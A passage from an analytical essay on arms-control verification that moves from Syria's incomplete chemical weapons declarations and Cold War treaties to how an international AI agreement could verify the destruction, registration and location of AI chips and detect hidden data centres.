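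The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its monthly report for May, confirms that all the declared chemicals shipped out of Syria in 2014 had been destroyed, and that inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But after twelve years of OPCW inquiries, the same report states that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

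From 2014 the inspectors recorded "outstanding issues", points on which the declaration did not match their samples, documents or interviews. By 2024, before Bashar al-Assad's government fell, they had opened 24 and resolved seven, according to the United Nations. The issues included undeclared research and the production of unknown quantities of weapons. By May 2026 they had opened 26 but still resolved only seven. The OPCW said the other 19 involved large quantities of potentially undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

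Chemical attacks also suggested that Syria had undeclared weapons. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017, declare any weapons it still had, and settle the outstanding issues. Syria did none of these, and member states suspended some of its rights in 2021. So for years the OPCW had good reason to think the declaration was incomplete, but it could not say where the missing weapons were.

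That changed only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites, handed over documents and let inspectors interview people who had worked on the programme. Syria had originally declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence* reported in 2025 that the OPCW had information about more than 100 others, and evidence of nerve agents in samples from one site. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations. Samples from barrels buried at one of them contained chemical warfare agents.

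At the beginning of that month, a team visited several undeclared locations on the northern coast and in central Syria and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (UN News, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Britain told the Security Council that the find was further proof of deception by Assad, and France warned that the size of the hidden programme was only beginning to emerge. Russia, Assad's former ally, objected that the OPCW was too quick to assign blame. It had long complained that the organisation kept the Syrian question open for political reasons. The discovery doesn't settle all 19 issues, but it shows that the inspectors were right to doubt the declaration.

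In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two stores for the new finds, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), an automatic transcript. In August inspectors found that these stocks matched the amended declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The bombs were "category three", which Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) explains as unfilled munitions and related equipment. They were the first chemical munitions the OPCW had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014. In late November, Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), written for the Syrian state news agency, reported that a first chemical missile had also been destroyed.

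The OPCW restored Syria's suspended rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026), but the search continues. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), another report by the state agency, says that, according to the organisation's director-general, a team identified more suspected weapons equipment in early November. In March the OPCW (2026) had begun a complete inventory of the programme's sites, equipment and munitions to establish a baseline, more than twelve years after Syria first declared its weapons.

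Evidence can disappear even when a government is helpful. In January 2026 inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that had been reported to them, but the cylinders were gone. Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a transcript, records that somebody had removed them and reportedly destroyed them at a local scrapyard. The Syrian army opened an investigation. If the cylinders were scrapped, Syria has repeated Iraq's mistake of 1991 on a small scale, and inspectors may never learn what was in them.

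### Accurate lists, missing entries

| | What the state declared | What others saw destroyed | How they checked the rest | What came out later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALT I, 1972 | No Soviet figure for land-based launchers | Old launchers, by satellite | Satellites counted launchers | No hidden silos known; warheads grew outside the limits |
| INF, 1987 | Missiles, launchers and sites | 2,692 missiles | Baseline counts, short-notice visits, factory gates, satellites | SS-23s in three allied states; a disputed new missile |
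| START I and New START | Missiles, bombers, launchers and bases, with regular updates | Surplus missiles, bombers and launchers | Data exchange, sample inspections, satellites | No large hidden force known; warhead numbers uncertain after inspections stopped |
| Iraq, 1991 | Part of its missile and chemical stocks, no biological weapons | 48 missiles, over 38,000 chemical munitions | Wide access, fragments and records | Most of the missing weapons no longer existed |
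| Syria, 2013 | About 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities | All of it | Samples, interviews and documents | Undeclared munitions and chemicals, and another production facility |

As far as anyone knows, no state in these cases successfully faked the destruction of a large number of weapons in front of inspectors. Zorin's government was right that inspectors could verify destruction without much intrusion. But its formula would have missed the SS-23s in Eastern Europe and the bombs in Syria, because nobody had put them on a list for destruction.

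Later experience also supports the American position, but only in part. Inspectors counted retained forces successfully under the START treaties without ruining anyone's deterrent. But McCloy also wanted them to find undeclared weapons, which was harder than counting weapons at declared bases, and access did not guarantee success. Inspectors in Iraq could go almost anywhere and still needed years to expose the biological programme. In Syria they identified many of the right questions but found the undeclared munitions only after a change of government.

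Iraq and Syria also show that gaps in a state's records are weak evidence of hidden weapons on their own. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has hidden weapons. The chance of finding gaps in its records is 90 per cent if it has hidden weapons, and 80 per cent if it has secretly destroyed them, as Iraq did. Finding gaps should then raise the government's estimate only from 50 to 53 per cent (0.45 ÷ 0.85), because both kinds of state would probably have them. This reasoning explains why a longer list of discrepancies did not make the case against Iraq much stronger. Fresh traces of nerve agent at an undeclared site, or an attack with a weapon the state said it no longer had, are much harder to explain innocently.

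### Concealment that nobody discovers

All this evidence comes from violations that somebody discovered. If a state hid missiles in 1988 and quietly scrapped them ten years later, the INF Treaty would look just as successful as it does now. Counting known violations therefore cannot show how often inspectors miss violations.

The best evidence on whether states declare all their weapons comes from Iraq and Syria, where outsiders eventually gained access to the sites, papers and people of a fallen government. Syria had hidden weapons, while Iraq had destroyed most of its stock. Two cases are too few to estimate how often states cheat, and both governments were dictatorships that had used chemical weapons, so they may not resemble the states in a future agreement. No one has searched Russia or the United States in the same way.

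The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how misleading a clean record can be. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty with no inspectors, and then ran a huge weapons programme in secret. A scientist who defected in 1989 gave Western governments a detailed account of it, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. American officials had suspected violations since at least 1980 but had badly underestimated the programme's size.

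## What confirmed destruction of AI chips would show

A secret biological weapons programme can fit inside ordinary-looking laboratories, but training a leading AI model is harder to disguise because it takes thousands of AI chips, which only a few companies can make. These chips perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers use them to train a model, which means adjusting the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and then to run it for users. Compute is computing power, either the capacity of a set of chips or the total number of operations in a job, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

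AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count can mislead. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, divides each chip's peak speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and the A100, which Nvidia was selling in large numbers in 2022, as about 0.32.

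Some proposed agreements would limit chips because they are easier to control than the other things that make AI more capable, such as better algorithms. Anyone who has an algorithm can copy it, whereas chips are expensive objects with a supply chain that depends on a few companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits.

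### A draft agreement that keeps the chips

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI with present methods. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it would stop anyone from building it until it was safe to do so, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that ran inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

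The main limits apply to training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more than that.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval, and inspectors monitor it.
- Training below 10²² FLOP is free of oversight.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement must stay below 10²³ FLOP.

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft therefore lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. States would have 120 days to move every larger cluster into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' type, number and location, and their serial numbers "where available".

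The draft does not generally require states to destroy their chips, but it counts broken, surplus and retired chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. States may not destroy chips without oversight, and nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission. A government that secretly shredded 50,000 chips would still have to account for them. Iraq put itself in that position in 1991, when it destroyed weapons without witnesses even though the Security Council had already required international supervision.

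Scher and colleagues also worry that someone might repair discarded chips and use them in an unmonitored facility. They suggest that governments buy up broken chips at a reduced price and certify that they have been destroyed.

Scher and colleagues considered a treaty that would prevent large training runs by destroying the hardware, instead of letting people keep it and monitoring its use. Destruction would lengthen the breakout time, which is how long a state that abandoned the agreement would need to build a superintelligence. If states dismantled both the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, and others would have time to intervene. But the world would lose the AI services that run on those chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can track chips and check how their owners use them, so they don't consider the longer warning clearly worth that loss.

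A state leaving the coalition would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, either move all its larger clusters abroad to a place the coalition's council approved or permanently disable them. This is meant to certify that the state can no longer train or run dangerous systems. The limit on its large clusters would in effect be zero, so inspectors would have to search for any it had kept as well as watch it move or disable the ones it declared.

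### Checking that a chip is gone

The draft leaves the method of destruction to an annex that nobody has written yet. Suppose a state has promised to destroy 10,000 H100s and delivers them to an agreed site. A sound check that they were destroyed would need at least four steps.

Inspectors would first compare each chip's serial number with a record. If the only record is the owner's register, a match proves little more than that the register agrees with the labels on the chips, so inspectors would also want the manufacturer's sales records. Labels are easy to move between chips, so a state could put the serial numbers of 10,000 working chips on 10,000 dead ones. Once the dead ones were destroyed, the working chips would be removed from the register but remain in the country.

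To guard against this, the inspectors run a known calculation on the chip and time it. A dead chip fails, and so does a slower model in an H100's casing. Testing all 10,000 would take a lot of servers and power, so they might pick a sample after the state has delivered the batch. If one chip in ten is a dud, testing 30 at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

A secret key stored inside a chip might also prove the chip's identity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss using such keys to confirm a chip's location, and warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. A stolen key would let someone fake the chip's identity in the same way.

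The next step is to disable the chip permanently. The safest method is to shred the processor together with its memory, which is valuable and could be reused in another chip. Erasing the software or cutting the cables is inadequate because a technician can reverse either. Removing the chip from its circuit board is only slightly better, since a repair shop can mount it on another. The weak point is the time between the test and the shredding, when someone could swap chips left overnight in an unguarded store. The inspectors therefore need to keep the chips in sight or under seal throughout.

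Finally, the inspectors issue a certificate with the serial number, the date and the method, and the technical body removes the chip from the register. It also has to check that nobody has claimed the same chip twice. If every step went well, the certificate is very good evidence that one particular working chip no longer exists.

Even accurate certificates of destruction can overstate a reduction. Suppose a state's register lists 100,000 chips, of which 8,000 are broken. If the state hands over the broken chips for destruction, its register falls by 8 per cent, but it still has all 92,000 working chips. This does no harm under the draft agreement, which gives states no credit towards a target for destroying chips. In a treaty that required cuts, inspectors should certify the destruction of broken chips, to prevent repairs, but should not count it as a reduction in working capacity.

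Obsolete chips cause a similar problem. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years, so a state will always have some that it was about to scrap. Suppose it has 300,000 A100s and 700,000 newer chips worth 2.3 H100-equivalents each. If it destroys the A100s, it gives up 30 per cent of its chips but less than 6 per cent of its compute. A treaty can avoid this by setting the cut in H100-equivalents.

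### Chips that never reach the shredder

For chips, the remainder formula becomes

**compute left = declared − destroyed + undeclared**

with every term in H100-equivalents. A state that declares 1 million, hides 50,000 and destroys 300,000 has 750,000 left. Finding the 50,000 takes other methods, such as tracing sales.

The hidden chips add only 7 per cent to the 700,000 the state admits to having. Jerome Wiesner argued in 1960 that inspectors could safely miss a few hidden missiles while both sides still had large legal forces. His argument would also be reasonable for a treaty meant to keep two countries roughly equal in compute, but it does not work for one meant to prevent large training runs, because what a hidden cluster can do does not depend on how many chips are in declared facilities. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 50,000 H100-equivalents would reach the banned level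 of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours, and a thousand would reach it in less than twelve days.

### How long a cut would last

Missile factories in 1961 did not double the world's arsenal every year. AI chip factories do rather more than that.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the latest estimate of the world stock. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, since new chips take months to install. Growth has since slowed a little. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, using figures from November 2026, reports that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate the stock would be around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. In the third quarter alone, the American company Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to 2 million H100s,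 a tenth of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025.

The compute sold each quarter has also been doubling about every nine months since 2024. The stock, growing 2.6 times a year, has nearly the same doubling time. There are signs of a further slowdown in sales, though Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant.

If the stock doubles every T months, then after states destroy a fraction f of it, the stock returns to its old size in

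**T × log₂(1/(1−f)) months**

After a fraction f is destroyed, 1−f remains, so the stock must grow by a factor of 1/(1−f) to recover, which takes log₂(1/(1−f)) doublings. A 30 per cent cut takes 0.51 doublings to reverse, or about four and a half months if the doubling time T is nine months. The American plan of 1962 allowed three years to make a cut of that size.

This formula overstates how long the stock takes to recover, because it assumes that chip purchases fall in proportion to the stock after the cut. Destroying existing chips does not slow the factories, and the owners may well order more. If output continues on its earlier path, recovery takes only T × log₂(1+f) months.

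| Share of the world stock destroyed | Months to recover if sales shrink with the stock | Months to recover if factories keep to their plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 9 | 5.3 |
| 65% | 13.6 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 30 | 8.3 |
| 100% | Never | 9 |

The bottom right-hand figure follows directly from the growth rate, though it looks wrong. If the stock of compute doubles in nine months, factories add as much in those months as they had supplied in all the years before. Even if states destroyed every AI chip on earth, factories could replace the lost compute within nine months.

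These figures are for the whole world, and a single country might recover faster or more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A country that depends on imports could find its chips much harder to replace, especially if its suppliers were on the other side of the treaty.

Better algorithms would gradually offset a cut in computing power even if the chip factories closed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that pace, developers with 30 per cent less compute could train models as capable as before after about four months. The draft restricts research on algorithms partly for this reason.

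It also addresses replacement. The council could limit annual chip production to what is needed to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. A cut could then last for years. But the limit is a promise about production, so inspectors would have to check it at the factories.

### What destruction alone can support

Destruction still has advantages, and they are greater with chips than they were with missiles. A state can send its chips to any agreed site by lorry, so inspectors need not visit its data centres or find out what it runs in them, whereas missile inspectors usually had to go to the missiles. No one can use a shredded chip for secret training, but a working chip needs monitoring for as long as it lasts. Shredders are also available now, while the technology for monitoring chips is immature. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring devices built into the chips to take another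 two to five years to develop, and would rely heavily on inspectors inside the data centres until then.

Destruction can therefore be a good opening gesture between governments that do not yet trust each other enough to allow inspections. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000, so 100,000 of them cost about $2.5 billion. A government that shreds that many working chips in front of its rival, while buyers everywhere are short of them, has given up something it wanted. Inspectors should test the chips even when the gesture is voluntary, because a government gives up very little by destroying broken or obsolete ones.

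Confirmed destruction can also support a promise to destroy a fixed amount, such as 300,000 H100-equivalents. Under Arthur Dean's 1962 rule that the obligation determines the type of control, such a promise requires nothing beyond the certificates.

A percentage cut also needs a verified baseline, and public estimates are too rough to supply one. The 90 per cent ranges in Epoch AI's sales database mostly span a factor of about two, so a 30 per cent cut could fall within the uncertainty. The database also does not account for chips that have gone out of service.

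Confirmed destruction would show even less about whether a state is keeping to a ceiling. Suppose a state with 1 million H100-equivalents promises to destroy 300,000 within a year. It destroys them in full view of inspectors, but keeps buying chips at the rate the world stock is growing and ends the year with about 2.3 million. It has kept its promise. If it had instead promised to hold no more than 700,000, it would be at more than three times its ceiling, and the inspectors who watched the destruction would have issued the same certificates.

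## Accounting for the AI chips that remain

To tell whether that state was under its ceiling, inspectors would have to count the chips it held at the end of the year and look for any it had not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the work similarly. Inspectors check that a state's declared large-scale computing follows the rules and that the state is doing no undeclared large-scale computing.

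For missiles, both tasks were mostly a matter of counting. A missile in its silo counts as one whatever its crew does, but a declared AI chip could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. Undeclared computing can therefore happen inside a data centre that inspectors already know about, as a job missing from the logs. It can also happen on hidden chips, either in one building or spread across many.

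Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, a check for known data centres. The operator logs every job, inspectors verify the log by rerunning some of the jobs, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator can account for 6.5 million of them, about 90 per cent. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. The remaining 700,000 chip-hours would then be enough for 10²⁴ operations, the most that the 2025 draft agreement allows for any training run, so the operator would not have ruled out a violation.

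Baker and colleagues suggest checking the logs with security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure their power use. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these. Even good sensors measure only the chips they are attached to, so inspectors looking for hidden chips need sales records, informants and satellite images.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals and found that these focused more on supervising known chips than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limits get lower, leaving a system that "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

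### Building a baseline

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Under the draft agreement, states would update theirs at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, so that inspectors could watch the move. But a registry compiled from owners' reports is only a declaration, and inspectors have to compare it with evidence the owners did not supply before it can serve as a baseline.

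In Appendix D of the draft, Scher and colleagues rate eleven methods of locating existing chips. They give separate ratings for a government searching its own country and for foreigners checking that it searched honestly. The table lists eight of the methods, with their ratings for foreign checkers and some ways a state might defeat each one.

| Method | Smallest cluster for which it is very useful, in H100-equivalents | How a state could evade it |
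| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory reports by owners | 16 | Leave chips out |
| Sales and supply-chain records | 16 | Buy through front companies, or make its own chips and alter the books |
| Whistleblowers | 16 | Employ a small, loyal staff |
| Watching the black market | 16 | Use its own buyers and avoid known dealers |
| Inspections | 100 | Move the chips before inspectors arrive |
| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000 | Use an existing factory, or build underground |
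| Electricity monitoring | 10,000 | Generate its own power, or share a site with a smelter |
| Location signals from chips | None; of some use at 16 to 100 | Refuse the software update, or steal a chip's secret key |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and some look generous. For example, whistleblowers can expose a cluster of 16 chips only if someone who knows about it wants to report it.

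Inspectors would start by collecting several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers, then compare them with what owners had reported. Scher and colleagues think even a secret government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of the records.

Factory records provide another count. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through TSMC, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. If each chip uses five stacks of memory and the memory makers delivered 5.5 million stacks, the chip maker should have made about 1.1 million chips. If it reports a million, inspectors can ask about the other 500,000 stacks. Some will have failed in assembly, and the scrap records should show how many.

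Inspectors can then compare the chips a country received with the chips they have found:

**unexplained = made or imported − exported − destroyed − located**

Suppose suppliers delivered 1,000,000 H100-equivalents to a country, which sold 40,000 of them abroad and destroyed 30,000 under supervision. If inspectors have located 870,000, then 60,000 are unaccounted for. These might be in a secret data centre, or in a warehouse or on a rubbish tip. Hans Blix faced the same difficulty with Iraq's 6,500 missing bombs. But chips have serial numbers, and sales records name the last known buyer, so inspectors have somewhere to start.

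Records of the world's AI chips already have a gap of this kind. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, since the total matches the world stock in that unit. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

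Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the total, but it looked only for large facilities and used only public sources. Inspectors with legal powers would locate many more chips, but they would still need very accurate records. An error of 1 per cent in a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, enough for twenty clusters of 10,000.

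The records are most convincing when another country holds them. If a state imports its chips, inspectors can check its declaration against the seller's books. When the chips are made domestically, the manufacturer that keeps the records and the buyer may both answer to the same government. American inspectors would face this problem in China, which has a growing chip industry of its own. Chinese inspectors would have to trust the sales books of American companies such as Nvidia, although they could compare them with TSMC's production figures.

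New chips should be easier to track than old ones. The draft would have inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and would stop production wherever they could not. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if this worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. Any chips a state had hidden by then would gradually wear out, and the state could not easily buy replacements.

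### Chips that have already gone missing

The United States has banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of the AI compute in China.

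Two cases account for most of the known volume. American prosecutors have charged employees of Supermicro, a server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI puts this at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, though the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth arrived. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted.

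Together with smaller cases, the allegations come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. To reach its estimate of 660,000, Epoch AI had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. If 150,000 of the alleged total reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, roughly Epoch AI's middle assumption, the true figure is 600,000. With the same 150,000, it is 1.5 million if they detect a tenth and less than 190,000 if they detect four-fifths.

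Epoch AI also made an estimate from the Chinese side of the trade, multiplying the number of dealers by what each might sell in a year. This gave about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the smuggling cases. The two estimates are reassuringly close, but some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. Both ranges are also very wide, with the one based on dealers running from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

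Customs data also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted of the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, at the same prices, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The method worked because Chinese customs officials had no reason to conceal the imports, but a government planning to break a treaty would not record them so carefully.

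Any baseline that relies on official sales would miss smuggled chips. China had perhaps 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. If it declared only those, its declaration would match the sellers' records, but both would omit 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. To declare those as well, China would have to admit to holding smuggled goods. An agreement would probably need an amnesty that let owners register smuggled chips without losing them or getting anyone prosecuted.

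*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, acknowledged to Congress at the beginning of December 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but said Nvidia had not known. Members of both parties want to see what the government told Nvidia about Megaspeed. Epoch AI's account gave Megaspeed's imports as at least $4.6 billion, but the total may be higher. *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports documents showing contracts worth $13.3 billion, though contracts do not prove delivery.

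### Checking where a chip is

The simplest check on a registry is to visit the declared address, but smugglers have already found a way around it. In written testimony to the House science committee, the analyst Gregory Allen cited a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information. Smugglers who had sent servers to China copied the serial numbers and attached the copies to other servers when they heard that an inspection was coming. An inspector who read only the labels would have concluded that every server was in place. Epoch AI's list of smuggled chips also includes those from a broker's $120 million order, which was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit by Nvidia's staff.

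Location verification uses signals from the chip itself instead of labels. Nvidia has developed optional software that uses the delay in network messages to indicate which country a processor is in, and the chip's own security features to protect the result. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the software as officially a tool for managing large numbers of chips.

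A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 400 kilometres each way, so the chip cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because a bad connection could also cause the delay. And if a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key, another machine near Singapore can send the reply instead.

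The Chip Security Act, a bill before the American Congress, would require a check of this kind for exported chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would allow methods including inspections, statements by companies and signals from the chips. In March 2026 the American semiconductor industry association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him the company could track its chips, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Radar Digital has since reported that the company will make tracking compulsory for certain foreign customers.

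In November 2026 legislators were still considering whether to include the act in the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the March version gives officials up to a year to impose the requirement and lets them choose a single method. If they choose inspections, the text requires only "periodic" ones. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, since otherwise owners can move chips before the inspectors arrive. The serial-number trick and the practice under New START both support this objection. Staffing is also a concern, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau that enforces American export controls as having extremely constrained resources.

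The act would supply only part of what a treaty needs. It covers chips that leave the United States or move within foreign countries, but most AI compute is in the United States, according to Epoch AI's figures. China would learn nothing from the act about the chips there.

Location signals also cannot find a chip that nobody has connected to the network. They can show that a registered chip has stopped replying, which gives inspectors a serial number and a last known address. Foster wants to go further with a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The licence would be checked before the chip could connect. If that worked, a stolen chip would be much less useful to the thief. But Scher and colleagues doubt that the security of current chips would withstand a determined government, and older chips would need an update that their owners could decline.

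### Looking for a hidden data centre

If the records don't account for 60,000 chips, inspectors have to look for buildings that could house them. AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which a data centre has to remove. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how conspicuous the cooling equipment would be for data centres of different sizes.

A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, though the chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd from above. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled machines like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary commercial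 air conditioning.

A test of Joshua Clymer's software for finding data centres in satellite pictures fits this reasoning. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold of 10,000 H100s rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues independently put the limit for intelligence agencies at around the same size.

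These results are for data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten give no percentage for the chance of finding a concealed one. They say only that concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A state might put the chips in an old factory that already has cooling towers, underground, or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether inspectors could detect submerged data centres by their heat, noise or appearance, which nobody had seriously investigated before.

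Electricity records help identify the same large sites. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and some factories also run continuously. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, an average of about 75 megawatts each. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would use less than a seventh of the average mine's capacity. There are few enough mines and aluminium smelters that inspectors could visit them all, as Scher and colleagues suggest for the smelters.

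Smaller sites are harder to find because inspectors would have to check far more innocent buildings. Suppose a test could detect a data centre with 100 chips and gave a false alarm for only one ordinary building in a hundred. If inspectors used it on a million medium-sized commercial buildings, it would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. The utility company would also have to hand over its records, and a state running a secret project might order it not to.

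People may be the best source of information on small sites, because somebody has to order the equipment, install the cooling and write the software. If each person involved has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 87 per cent with 200 staff (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and 18 per cent with 20. These figures are only illustrative, and a government would choose people it trusted. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but for this reason consider their effectiveness unclear.

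The draft agreement would allow foreign inspectors who suspect a violation to demand a challenge inspection, a visit to a place they choose. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach declared clusters from an international airport within 12 hours. If they took that long to reach a suspected site, a cluster of 10,000 chips would probably still be there, because that many chips fill more than a thousand servers and depend on heavy electrical and cooling equipment. But sixteen chips fit into two servers, which somebody could drive away in a van before they arrived.

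Several weak methods can together give a good chance of detection. If sales records have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a hidden site, satellites 40 per cent and informants 30 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79 per cent (1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7). But this calculation assumes the methods fail independently. A state could weaken all three at once by making its own chips, installing them in a military tunnel and employing only officers.

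### Sixteen chips or several thousand

How small a cluster inspectors need to find depends on what the agreement forbids. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the time to reach the draft's limit is

**10²⁴ ÷ (number of H100s × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) seconds**

This is 250,000 seconds, or about three days, for 10,000 H100s and about five years for 16. Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast.

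| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ at 40% utilisation | Time on the draft's assumptions | When Appendix D would have clusters of this size registered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

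The draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, partly because a cluster that size would have to run without interruption for years to break the compute limit, whereas 1,000 H100s could break it in a month or less. Scher and colleagues also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and few individuals own more than 16 AI chips. They expect the 16-chip threshold to be hard to enforce and think a lower one would be harder.

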